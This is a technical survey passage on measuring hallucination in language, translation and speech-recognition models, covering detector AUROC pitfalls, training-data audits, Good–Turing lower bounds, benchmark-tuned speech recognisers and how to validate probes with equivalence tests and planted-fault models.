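In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six sets of questions and argue that the way four of the sets were built reveals which answers are hallucinated. These sets pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one written in advance, and the wording often differs in obvious ways. In one pair from HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, the correct answer is "New York City", while the hallucinated one is a full sentence placing two skyscrapers in Albany. A rule that labelled every complete sentence a hallucination would get this pair right.

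As a check, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a score based only on how similar the hallucinated answer's wording was to the reference answer's. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own detector, which uses a model's internal states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

They also tested a disturbance method, which swapped names, changed numbers or added negations in an answer and compared the model's internal states before and after. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68 on the six sets. This result is weak evidence against the methods above, because the disturbance method changed the answer and used a different kind of training, and the comparison didn't include SHINE or any of the others.

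Some of the conclusions in *PARALLAX* are stronger than its results support. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, one of the two sets with freely written answers, but the main table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. On HaluBench, the other such set, the wording score still reached 0.77, so some textual clues remained in the freely written answers. The best detectors scored 0.91 there, which suggests that they used something beyond wording.

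SHINE's accuracy of 83% to 89% on HaluEval is therefore poor evidence that it detects hallucinations in ordinary use. The other four methods do not have this problem because the researchers tested them on answers the models wrote themselves.

### The same AUROC, different hallucination rates

Even without these flaws, a detector's AUROC doesn't show how often a model hallucinates. Suppose Models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions, and a detector gives every answer a score from 1 to 3:

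| Model | Answers | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 correct | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| X | 100 hallucinated | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 600 correct | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Y | 400 hallucinated | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In both models, half the hallucinations score 3 and beat every correct answer. The other half score 2, so they beat half the correct answers and tie with the rest. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC is

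$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.875$$

for both models, although X hallucinates on 10% of questions and Y on 40%.

A tester could instead compare average scores, which are 1.6 for X and 1.9 for Y. This ranks the models correctly, but only because a score means the same thing in both. If the disturbance affected X more strongly and raised all its scores by one point, X's average would be 2.6. X would then look worse than Y, although both AUROCs would still be 0.875.

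Such a shift could easily happen with the methods above. Liu and colleagues chose a maximum noise of 0.03 for Mistral-7B and 0.07 for Llama-2-7B on the same arithmetic problems, because those values worked best. The length of a gradient depends on the number and scale of a model's weights. Luo and colleagues trained separate networks for each model, so equal scores from two of these networks need not mean the same thing. A detector that responds only to the question has the opposite problem, because it gives both models the same score on the same questions, whatever they answer.

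Repeated errors can make a worse model look better. Answer entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong. If Y gave most of its wrong answers consistently, while X's answers varied on questions it usually got right, Y would have the lower average entropy despite hallucinating four times as often.

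## What training-data audits find and what probes find

Altering a model's inputs can show that it is fragile, but not which training examples are responsible. In a training-data audit, the auditor looks for those examples by examining the data or by retraining models on parts of it and comparing their behaviour.

### Retraining and influence estimates

Retraining gives the most direct evidence about causes, because the auditor changes the data and sees what happens. Raunak and colleagues did this with ten small models to estimate which sentences translation models memorise. The larger memorisation study that followed trained 200 models in about 1,200 GPU hours. Training that many models is practical for small translation models but not for a leading language model. The results are also averages over many training runs, so they describe the usual effect of a training example, not its effect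 on a particular model.

Influence estimates try to avoid retraining by using gradients to predict how a model's output would have changed if a certain example had been missing from its training data. *TRAK* (2023) describes one such method and tests it on fact tracing. The researchers trained a language model further on abstracts, picked out the questions it could answer only afterwards, and checked whether the method retrieved the abstracts that state the answers. But an abstract that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from. A hallucinated claim may not be stated in any document, so success on this task is weak evidence that a method can trace hallucinations.

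The computation required is another obstacle. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) call influence functions, the classic form of these estimates, intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

### Searching the training data for an output

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. It searches all of that data for passages that match a model's response word for word. For the largest model it supported in 2025, the data contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

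The search uses an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it. A program can then find a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. OLMoTrace finds the longest matches in the response, keeps those made of the rarest combinations of words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk space and no GPU.

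A training-data audit can lead directly to a repair. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes an OLMo model that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from a later stage of training, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its next model. Liu does not report whether the removal fixed the error.

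The tool's developers warn that a match does not prove a cause. When they had GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, it judged only 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation.

Exact matching can also miss the source of a hallucination. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) prompted a later Ai2 model to write a conference biography of him. Its reasoning contained false claims that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents about other people. The false claims were probably new combinations of familiar parts, in which case no sentence in the training data stated them.

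Small changes in wording also make it harder to trace text to its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

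*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also finds near-matches, allowing for substituted, added and missing words. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 0.3 seconds, using a 21.6-terabyte index. It found test questions in training data that exact searches had missed. But near-matches can mislead when the search is used to study hallucinations. The method gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62 because the words occur in similar contexts, but a model that confuses the two has made a factual error.

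A developer can avoid searching the training data afterwards by recording sources during training. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a language model to add a tag to each response naming the source of its knowledge. This could help with short answers, which contain too little text to search for. On one set of questions, a word-matching search traced none of the short answers. But the developer has to choose this approach before training. According to the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), training loses the link between outputs and sources unless someone preserves it.

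### Toxic translations and copied transcripts

Guerreiro and colleagues traced one kind of hallucination in the M2M translation models to text collected from the web. More than one in eight of the models' hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. The same toxic passages appeared for many different source sentences and in the output of several models, so the researchers suspected the training data. They searched the Common Crawl collections used to build it and found reference translations that matched the toxic outputs exactly.

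The match is convincing because the text was unrelated to the sentences the models were translating. SMaLL100 copied toxic hallucinations from its teacher, the largest M2M model. An auditor who examined only SMaLL100's original training sentences, and not its teacher's data and outputs, could miss where the hallucinations came from.

Frieske and Shi had the advantage of already knowing the fault. They searched for similar training transcripts, giving rare words more weight, and traced most of the unique-repeat recogniser's hallucinations to the repeated wrong transcripts.

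The same search found no source for most hallucinations by the unique-unique model, whose wrong transcripts were all different. Its training data was still at fault, because it paired thousands of recordings with the wrong transcripts. Searching the transcripts alone could not reveal this, since each one was an ordinary English sentence. An auditor has to compare each transcript with its recording to detect the fault.

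### Filters for mismatched pairs

A filter scores how well the two halves of every pair in the training set match, then removes the worst pairs. Raunak and colleagues suggest filtering to reduce natural hallucinations but did not test it.

A simple filter that deletes every repeated translation could do damage, because it would remove many sentence pairs that are probably fine. In the original corpus of 160,000 pairs, the method for estimating hallucinations found 1,900 cases in which different source sentences shared a translation. Only 41 of these were also among the 1% of pairs whose source and translation were least alike. Removing memorised pairs could also do damage, since the later memorisation study found that this tended to make models hallucinate more.

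Developers also need to filter data that models have generated. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues had their faulty models translate a million English sentences into German. The estimator flagged 7,280 translations by the unique-repeat model and 5,009 by the unique-unique model, but only 3 and 12 by the other two. Cleaning only the original corpus would leave all of these translations in the new training data.

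### Counting facts that occur only once

An audit of a language model's training data can sometimes predict a minimum hallucination rate without looking at any outputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives such a minimum from the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday.

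The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the facts in a large random sample occur only once, then about 20% of further draws will be facts that weren't in the sample. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often statements occur, must assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. It can't separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

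Let $n$ be the number of training documents, $\widehat{MF}$ the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by $n$, $|F|$ the number of facts and $|H|$ the number of plausible falsehoods. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and each contains at most one such fact.
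- The training data contains no false statements.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and their expected frequencies are the same.

In *Innovation* (2026), removing the assumption about expected frequencies makes the error term grow with the size of the training data, and the bound eventually becomes meaningless.

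Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If $N$ is the number of training examples, $sr$ the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data, $|E|$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ the miscalibration, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

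A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples and an $sr$ of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90%, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors.

An auditor has to calculate $sr$ as a share of mentions, not people. Suppose the data contains 100 birthdays, and 20 occur once while 80 occur ten times each. The 20 are a fifth of the birthdays but only 20 of the 820 mentions, so $sr$ is 2.4%. Removing duplicate documents also changes the count, because a birthday that appeared only on three copies of the same page will then occur once.

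The bound covers only part of what people call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that published books and articles usually appear in many places, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references. It doesn't cover arithmetic either, because arithmetic follows rules. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for hallucinations that can be checked against a source text, including those in translation.

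The number of facts that appear only once in the training data also can't be used to rank models trained on the same data, because it is the same for all of them. The bound on hallucination still applies after pretraining, but further training can make a model less calibrated, and then it may hallucinate less. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, even if many facts appear only once in its training data.

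### The same data but different hallucination rates

Training data does not fully explain why the M2M translation models hallucinate. The three sizes were trained on the same data but hallucinated at different rates, and the largest was more fragile than the smallest when translating altered sentences into Asturian. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such failures may arise in ways unrelated to the training data.

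SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than any of them on low-resource languages. It was trained on a subset of the same data, with an equal number of sentence pairs for each translation direction. It also has a 3-layer decoder instead of a 12-layer one, which Guerreiro and colleagues think makes it rely more on the source sentence. Because both the data and the decoder differ, their results can't separate the two effects.

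The training data that the M2M models share still seems to affect which sentences they fail on. When one M2M model produced text unrelated to the source, replacing its output with another M2M model's translation helped less often than when the model produced repetitive loops. Models from outside the family improved the translations more. An audit might therefore explain why several models fail on the same sentence, but not why one of them fails more often overall.

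### Inferring training exposure from behaviour

Without the training data, a tester can still look for signs that a model has adapted to a particular dataset. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, tested whether 11 open speech recognisers reproduce a benchmark's transcripts even when the audio doesn't support them.

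Most of the tests used VoxPopuli, a public set of European Parliament recordings whose transcripts contain many errors. The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- **Wrong reference transcripts.** A speaker says "Thank you Mr President", but the official transcript has only "Mr President". The test counts how often a recogniser reproduces such errors. Four recognisers served as a panel, and the researchers used the 1,113 errors on which the panel agreed. Human annotators had also marked 93% of them.
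- **Silenced numbers.** The researchers silenced a number in the recording, with a margin of 0.12 seconds, and counted how often the recogniser wrote the exact number anyway.
- **Spelling switches.** VoxPopuli writes "Mr" and LibriSpeech writes "Mister", although they sound the same. Within LibriSpeech, some transcripts have "anyone" and others "any one". The test checks whether a recogniser switches spelling to suit each recording.

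The spelling score is the lower of two success rates. A recogniser that writes "Mr" for 90% of the VoxPopuli cases and "Mister" for 80% of the LibriSpeech cases scores 0.8. One that always writes "Mister" scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores no more than 0.5 on average.

As a control, the researchers collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks by 14 new readers, all recorded after the recognisers' training had ended. They also used a speech generator to produce the same sentences in different voices, some cloned from speakers in the benchmark and some generic.

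### The silent-audio correction

A recogniser might guess a silenced number from the surrounding words. To allow for this, Lebryk and colleagues compare the probability of the number $r$ given the rest of the recording $x$ with its probability given a completely silent recording $x_\varnothing$. The recogniser has the same surrounding text both times. The difference, which they call audio lift, is

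$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\ln p(r \mid x) - \ln p(r \mid x_\varnothing)}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

If the rest of the recording raises the probability of "fifty" from 1% to 20%, the lift is 3.0 divided by 5, or 0.6. A positive lift means something in the audio made the number more likely, even though the number itself was inaudible.

The correction has two weaknesses. First, complete silence is an unusual input, and some recognisers respond to it by ending the transcript. One gave this a probability of 0.76, so the researchers removed that option from both calculations. Second, later words in the recording may help the recogniser predict the number, and the silent version lacks them. The generic voices read the same sentences, so if the lift falls when only the voice changes, later words can't be the whole explanation.

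### Results for the 11 recognisers

The table gives the main results. The fresh recordings are the speeches from June 2026, and the last two columns show the audio lift for silenced numbers.

| Recogniser | Wrong references reproduced, VoxPopuli (%) | Wrong references reproduced, fresh (%) | Silenced numbers written, VoxPopuli (%) | Silenced numbers written, fresh (%) | Lift, VoxPopuli recording | Lift, generic voice |
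|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23.3 | 15.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Higgs-Audio | 21.1 | 16.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Granite-Speech | 20.8 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 18.8 | 19.3 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Parakeet | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 1.5 | −0.60 | −1.14 |
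| Moonshine | 5.6 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 3.5 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 6.2 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.8 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 0.70 | 1.01 |

The six recognisers at the top of the table also have the lowest word error rates (WERs) on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while all the others have WERs of at least 6.5%. On the fresh speeches, the six reproduced 12% to 19% of the wrong references and the other five 7% to 14%, so the large gap on VoxPopuli mostly disappeared, although Phi-4-Multimodal's rate didn't fall. Exact comparisons between the two sets are unsafe because the fresh set has different sentences and errors.

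The evidence from silenced numbers is strongest for Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen. Only these two models wrote significantly more of the silenced numbers for VoxPopuli recordings than for new speakers' voices reading the same sentences. When the researchers kept only numbers that were hard to guess from the text, Cohere-Transcribe's rate rose from 27% to 36%, so easy guesses don't explain its success. Whisper's lift was higher with a generic voice, which is the opposite of what tuning to the benchmark would produce.

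Six recognisers switched between "Mr" and "Mister" significantly more accurately than chance, and eight scored above 0.5 on "anyone" and "any one". The second result is more surprising because both spellings come from LibriSpeech, so a recogniser can't choose the right one just by recognising the dataset.

Whether a model reproduced wrong references depended on narrow cues in the audio. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip cut Cohere-Transcribe's rate from 30% to 6%. The recogniser could evidently detect the opening "thank you", because it transcribed the words 94% of the time when given only the opening, yet it left them out every time it was given the full clip.

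### Hallucination or tuning to a benchmark?

Only part of this behaviour resembles hallucination. A recogniser produces unsupported text when it writes an inaudible number or adds a word found only in the faulty transcript. But leaving out "thank you" is an omission, and "Mr" is a correct way to write what the speaker said. Wrong references mostly have errors in just a word or two, whereas Frieske and Shi looked for unrelated sentences.

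The silenced-number test can miss hallucinations because it counts only the exact number from the reference. If the speaker said "fifty", a recogniser that writes "seventy" gets the same score as one that leaves a gap. A test for hallucination would count either number against the recogniser.

For example, Whisper large-v3 reproduced the fewest wrong references of all 11 recognisers, but in other studies it often invented text when nobody was speaking.

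The results still matter for hallucination tests because they make public error rates a less reliable way to match models. Lebryk and colleagues suppressed the benchmark-specific behaviour by changing the recognisers' internal activations. WER rose when they scored the output against the official transcripts but fell by 25% to 40% against corrected ones. Two recognisers with equal official WERs may therefore differ in accuracy.

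Altering the recordings can also suppress the behaviour. Moderate background noise reduced Canary-Qwen's rate of reproducing wrong references from 22% to 3%, but left Cohere-Transcribe's at 29%. Someone who adds noise to a benchmark recording may therefore be comparing a recogniser's tuned behaviour with its ordinary behaviour, and the difference between the two will vary by model.

The study doesn't establish how the recognisers came to behave this way. In the most widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but the six high-scoring recognisers reproduced a slightly smaller share of wrong references for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Lebryk and colleagues mention leaked test data, memorisation and choosing between versions of a model by benchmark score as possible causes, but distinguishing these would take an audit. They also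 note that most of the recognisers with high rates trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR.

### How audits and probes compare

| | Training-data audit | Input-altering probe |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The training data; for retraining, also the training method | The model's outputs and usually correct answers; some probes need probabilities or activations |
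| Cost | Seconds per output with a ready-made index; about 1,200 GPU hours to retrain 200 small translation models | Two transcriptions per recording in the noise test; up to 31 translations per sentence in the two-threshold test |
| Cause identified | Copied text, mismatched pairs or rare facts; retraining can confirm a cause | None directly, though repeated outputs can suggest one |
| Coverage | Faults in the data that the method looks for, but not effects of model design or settings | Failures from any cause, but only on the inputs and alterations tested |
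| Guidance for repair | Which examples to correct or remove | Which inputs cause trouble |
| Ease of gaming | A developer can withhold data or describe it selectively | A developer can train on the same alterations or on the public test set |

The table doesn't count human work. A noise test on 1,000 recordings needs only 2,000 transcriptions, but someone has to check the reference transcripts. In VoxPopuli, for example, the reference transcripts for about 40% of the test clips contain at least one error that the panel agreed on.

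### What outsiders can learn in 2026

Outsiders can fully audit only a few models. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, which it selected from a collection of about 9.3 trillion tokens. Willison names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other fully open models. Most "open" models come with weights but no training data, so outsiders can examine their activations but can't search the training data for the source of an output.

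The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the kinds and approximate amounts of data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A system that can only transcribe speech is probably exempt because it isn't general-purpose.

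A tester may learn from such a summary that a model was trained on a certain public dataset, which is a reason to choose test material from elsewhere. The summary doesn't contain the documents, so nobody can use it to find a mismatched pair, count how often a birthday occurs or trace a sentence.

A buyer choosing between closed models has to rely on probes, preferably with recordings or questions created after the models' training ended. A developer who already knows that a model hallucinates will usually learn more from an audit. If the model keeps producing the same sentence, an exact search of the training data is quick and may find it. If the output is unrelated to the input but new each time, checking the data for mismatched pairs is more promising. If the model invents details about obscure people, counting how often the data mentions those people can show whether it had much chance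 of learning the facts.

When both an audit and a probe are possible, it often makes sense to probe first, because the failures narrow what the auditor has to look for. Guerreiro and colleagues worked in roughly this order when they noticed the repeated toxic translations and then searched Common Crawl. After removing the suspect data and retraining, a developer can probe the model again with new inputs to check whether the failures have stopped. The audit should come first if the developer may have trained on the alterations the tester plans to use, since a good result would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other alterations.

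## How to validate a probe on models with equal error rates

If a probe gives a worse score to the less accurate of two models, it may only be measuring accuracy. Almost any test, even one unrelated to hallucination, will separate a speech recogniser with a word error rate (WER) of 5% from one with a WER of 15%. A more convincing validation compares models that make ordinary errors equally often, but one of which hallucinates more. The experiment with planted faults in speech recognisers came close to this, but its main faulty model had a WER of 13.9% and the clean one 11.4%.

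### Showing that two error rates are equal

Finding no significant difference between two error rates doesn't show that they are equal. A small test will find no significant difference between many pairs of models simply because it is too imprecise. The tester needs an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. It assumes that the true difference $d$ is at least as large as a margin $\Delta$, which the tester sets in advance, and asks whether the data rule this out:

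$$H_0: |d| \ge \Delta \qquad\qquad H_1: |d| < \Delta$$

The usual procedure is to test separately whether the difference $d$ is above $-\Delta$ and whether it is below $\Delta$, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for $d$ lies between those limits.

Suppose the margin is one point of WER and two recognisers differ by 0.6 points. The table gives invented results for a small test and a large one.

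| Recordings | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.9 to 2.1 | −0.7 to 1.9 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Yes | Yes |

Only the large test establishes that the models match, because it shows that the difference between them, though real, is smaller than the margin. Calling them equal after the small test would be careless, because the true gap could still be almost two points.

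Services that don't differ significantly in a published comparison may still differ in accuracy. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 services that run open-weight language models with copies that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Of these, 24 scored significantly below the company's copy. The other 79 may not match it either, because the 95% intervals for the overall score average about ±4.3 points. Artificial Analysis raised the number of repeats for its long-document test from 10 to 25, since noise in that test could hide real differences elsewhere in the index. The test's average interval shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points, though corrected answers and an updated grader may also have helped.

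The index also gives testers a reason to use the same service throughout. Providers compress a model's weights or limit its output length to save money, so two copies of the same model may differ.

The margin must be small compared with the hallucination gap that the probe is supposed to detect. Suppose that, among ordinary recognisers, the hallucination rate rises by half a point for each extra point of WER. With a margin of one point, general inaccuracy could then account for up to half a point of the gap. That is a small fraction of the gap if the two models hallucinate on 2% and 10% of recordings, but half of it if they hallucinate on 1% and 2%.

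### Accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions

For language models, the tester also has to decide which error rate to match, because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark of short factual questions that counts unattempted questions as neither correct nor incorrect. By OpenAI's account, a good model should answer as many questions correctly as possible while giving few incorrect answers.

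On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's 2025 models on these questions. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Share of answers (%) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 54 | 76 |
| Wrong, out of all questions not answered correctly | 33 | 99 |

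The models' accuracies differ by only two points, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A tester could treat them as a matched pair if the baseline is accuracy and the margin is wide enough, but not if the baseline is the share of wrong answers. Using that share would also mean matching the models on what the probe is meant to detect.

More recent models show the same pattern. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to early 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55%. Their net scores, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, are 16 and 33, so the older model got about 40% of the questions wrong and the newer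 one about 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate, which here means wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, fell by 38 percentage points.

Even with 6,000 questions, this match is only approximate. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 90% interval of about −0.5 to 2.5 points for the difference in accuracy. This is enough to show that the models are equivalent within three points, but not within two. If both models had a true accuracy of 55%, an equivalence test with a two-point margin would need about 10,600 questions per model to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent. Comparing the models question by question would usually require fewer.

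Models matched on an overall score can still have different error rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on the company's general intelligence index, and their net scores on AA-Omniscience are 42 and 43. But Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and about 7.5% incorrectly, while Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% incorrectly.

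Argon is less accurate than Astra but gives fewer wrong answers, so the pair could still be useful for validation despite being badly matched on accuracy. A probe that only measured accuracy would favour Astra. If the probe favours Argon, accuracy can't be the reason, so a pair like this can be more informative than a matched one.

Both models have to answer the same version of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, and Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, compared with 15% on the old one. Accuracy should be reported with the hallucination rate, because a model can get a low rate by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, probably for this reason.

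The models in all these pairs differ mainly in how willing they are to say that they don't know. A tester can measure that by counting abstentions on the original inputs, so a probe for language models should have to do better than such a count. One way to check is to choose models with similar accuracy and abstention rates. Their rates of wrong answers on the original questions will then also be similar, because the three rates add up to 100%. Any difference in susceptibility can appear only when the tester alters the questions, and the tester needs human labels for the altered questions to know whether the difference is real.

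### Total errors or ordinary errors

Speech recognisers and translation models rarely abstain, but their error rates include hallucinated words. In the earlier example of two recognisers, each with a WER of 8%, half of one recogniser's errors came from 40 invented transcripts. Without those 40 utterances, its WER is 4.2%, so it is much better than the other at ordinary recognition.

Matching models on total WER shows a buyer whether the probe adds anything to a published table of error rates. A researcher who wants to rule out ordinary inaccuracy should instead match on the WER of outputs that people have judged free of hallucination. The two kinds of match need different pairs of models, and full validation requires the probe to work on both.

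The recognisers' error rates also have to match on the altered recordings, because recognisers with equal error rates on clean speech may have different ones in noise. The tester should therefore report both ordinary errors and hallucinations at every noise level.

### Models to train for the validation

Released models rarely come in suitable pairs, and nobody knows their true susceptibility. Training small models with known faults solves both problems. A speech validation could use four groups:

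| Group | How to make it | Ordinary errors | Expected result from a valid probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct transcripts | Low | Low susceptibility |
| Faulty | Some recordings paired with unrelated transcripts | Raised | High susceptibility |
| Handicapped | Correct transcripts, but fewer of them | Same as the faulty group | Low susceptibility |
| Fragile | Correct transcripts, but no training that protects against noise | Low on clean speech, high in noise | Low susceptibility, although the output changes a lot |

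The most important comparison is between the faulty and handicapped groups. The researcher can make the handicapped models as inaccurate as the faulty ones by adjusting the amount of correct data. If the probe gives both groups equally bad scores, it measures inaccuracy.

The fragile group tests for a different mistake. Noise might make these recognisers get nearly every word wrong without inventing a sentence, and a probe that counts any large change in the output would wrongly rate them as prone to hallucinate. The researcher has to confirm from human labels that these models don't hallucinate more than the clean ones. If they do, a recogniser without a text-generating decoder may be a better choice.

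A fragile control may already exist among language models. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index includes a hallucination test and a separate invariance test, which checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the answer options are reordered or reworded. A model that does badly on invariance but rarely gives wrong answers could serve as the control.

Each group needs several training runs from different random settings. Neither of the earlier studies with planted faults reported repeated runs. Five runs for each of the four groups would make 20 models, which is feasible for small recognisers.

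### Labels, thresholds and noise

A planted fault gives researchers reason to expect hallucinations but doesn't prove they occur. The model may learn little from a few mismatched pairs, or the fault may only affect inputs the test leaves out. People therefore have to label outputs from every group, without knowing which model produced them or whether the input was altered. They should label some outputs the probe passed as well as those it flagged, to find hallucinations it missed.

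The validation should also include natural hallucinations, because a planted fault may be unlike any fault in a released model. HALAS, the collection of earnings-call transcripts with human labels, can serve as a standard for seven recognisers, although its clips are unusually difficult. A probe that finds planted faults but does not predict the human-labelled hallucination rates may detect only the kind of fault its developers planted.

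The researcher should set the thresholds on one group of models and recordings and test them on another, with no speaker appearing in both. The models need to be split as well as the recordings because a threshold can suit the errors of one faulty model. For language models, private questions help show whether familiarity with a public test set has influenced the results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so there is little sign of such influence on that benchmark.

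Testing several noise levels avoids relying on one that happens to suit one model. Listeners can establish the loudest noise at which people still understand the speech, and the researcher can then test four or five levels below it. The faulty group should do worse than the handicapped group at most of these levels. Picking only the level with the clearest result raises the risk of a false positive. With five independent tests at a 5% significance threshold, at least one will appear significant by chance about 23% of the time.

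At each level, the researcher should report the hallucination rate on unaltered inputs, the rate on altered ones, and the share of previously good outputs that became hallucinations. The change alone can hide which model hallucinates most, and the rate on altered inputs alone can't show whether the alteration had any effect.

### The problem with items every model gets right

If each model is tested only on items it first handled correctly, the models are tested on different items. A shared set, like the one Guerreiro and colleagues used for translation, avoids this but introduces another bias because most of its items are easy.

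Equal accuracy doesn't remove this bias. Suppose Models X and Y each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 400 easy questions that both get right. After a change of wording, the models fail at these rates:

| Questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 400 that both answered correctly | 1% | 2% |
| 200 that only this model answered correctly | 20% | 5% |
| All 600 that this model answered correctly | 7.3% | 3% |

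Y looks worse on the shared questions, but X looks more than twice as bad on each model's full set of correct answers. Neither result is wrong, but the shared set leaves out the harder questions, where most of X's failures occur. The full sets contain different questions for each model, and X's 200 may be harder. Publishing both results would show that the ranking depends on which questions are used, and human labels on all 1,000 questions could show how the models behave on those they first got wrong.

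Selecting questions that the model answered correctly also favours lucky guesses. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, it may pass the first check by chance and then fail 30% of the time when asked again, even with the same wording. A tester who asks only once after altering the question would blame the alteration for all these failures. The tester can avoid this by using the first answer only to select questions, then collecting a new answer to the original wording and comparing it with the answer to the altered one.

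### How many items a comparison needs

Hallucinations are often rare, so the number of items can be the main obstacle. To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with separate items for each model, a tester needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items per model. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

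| Hallucination rates | Items per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

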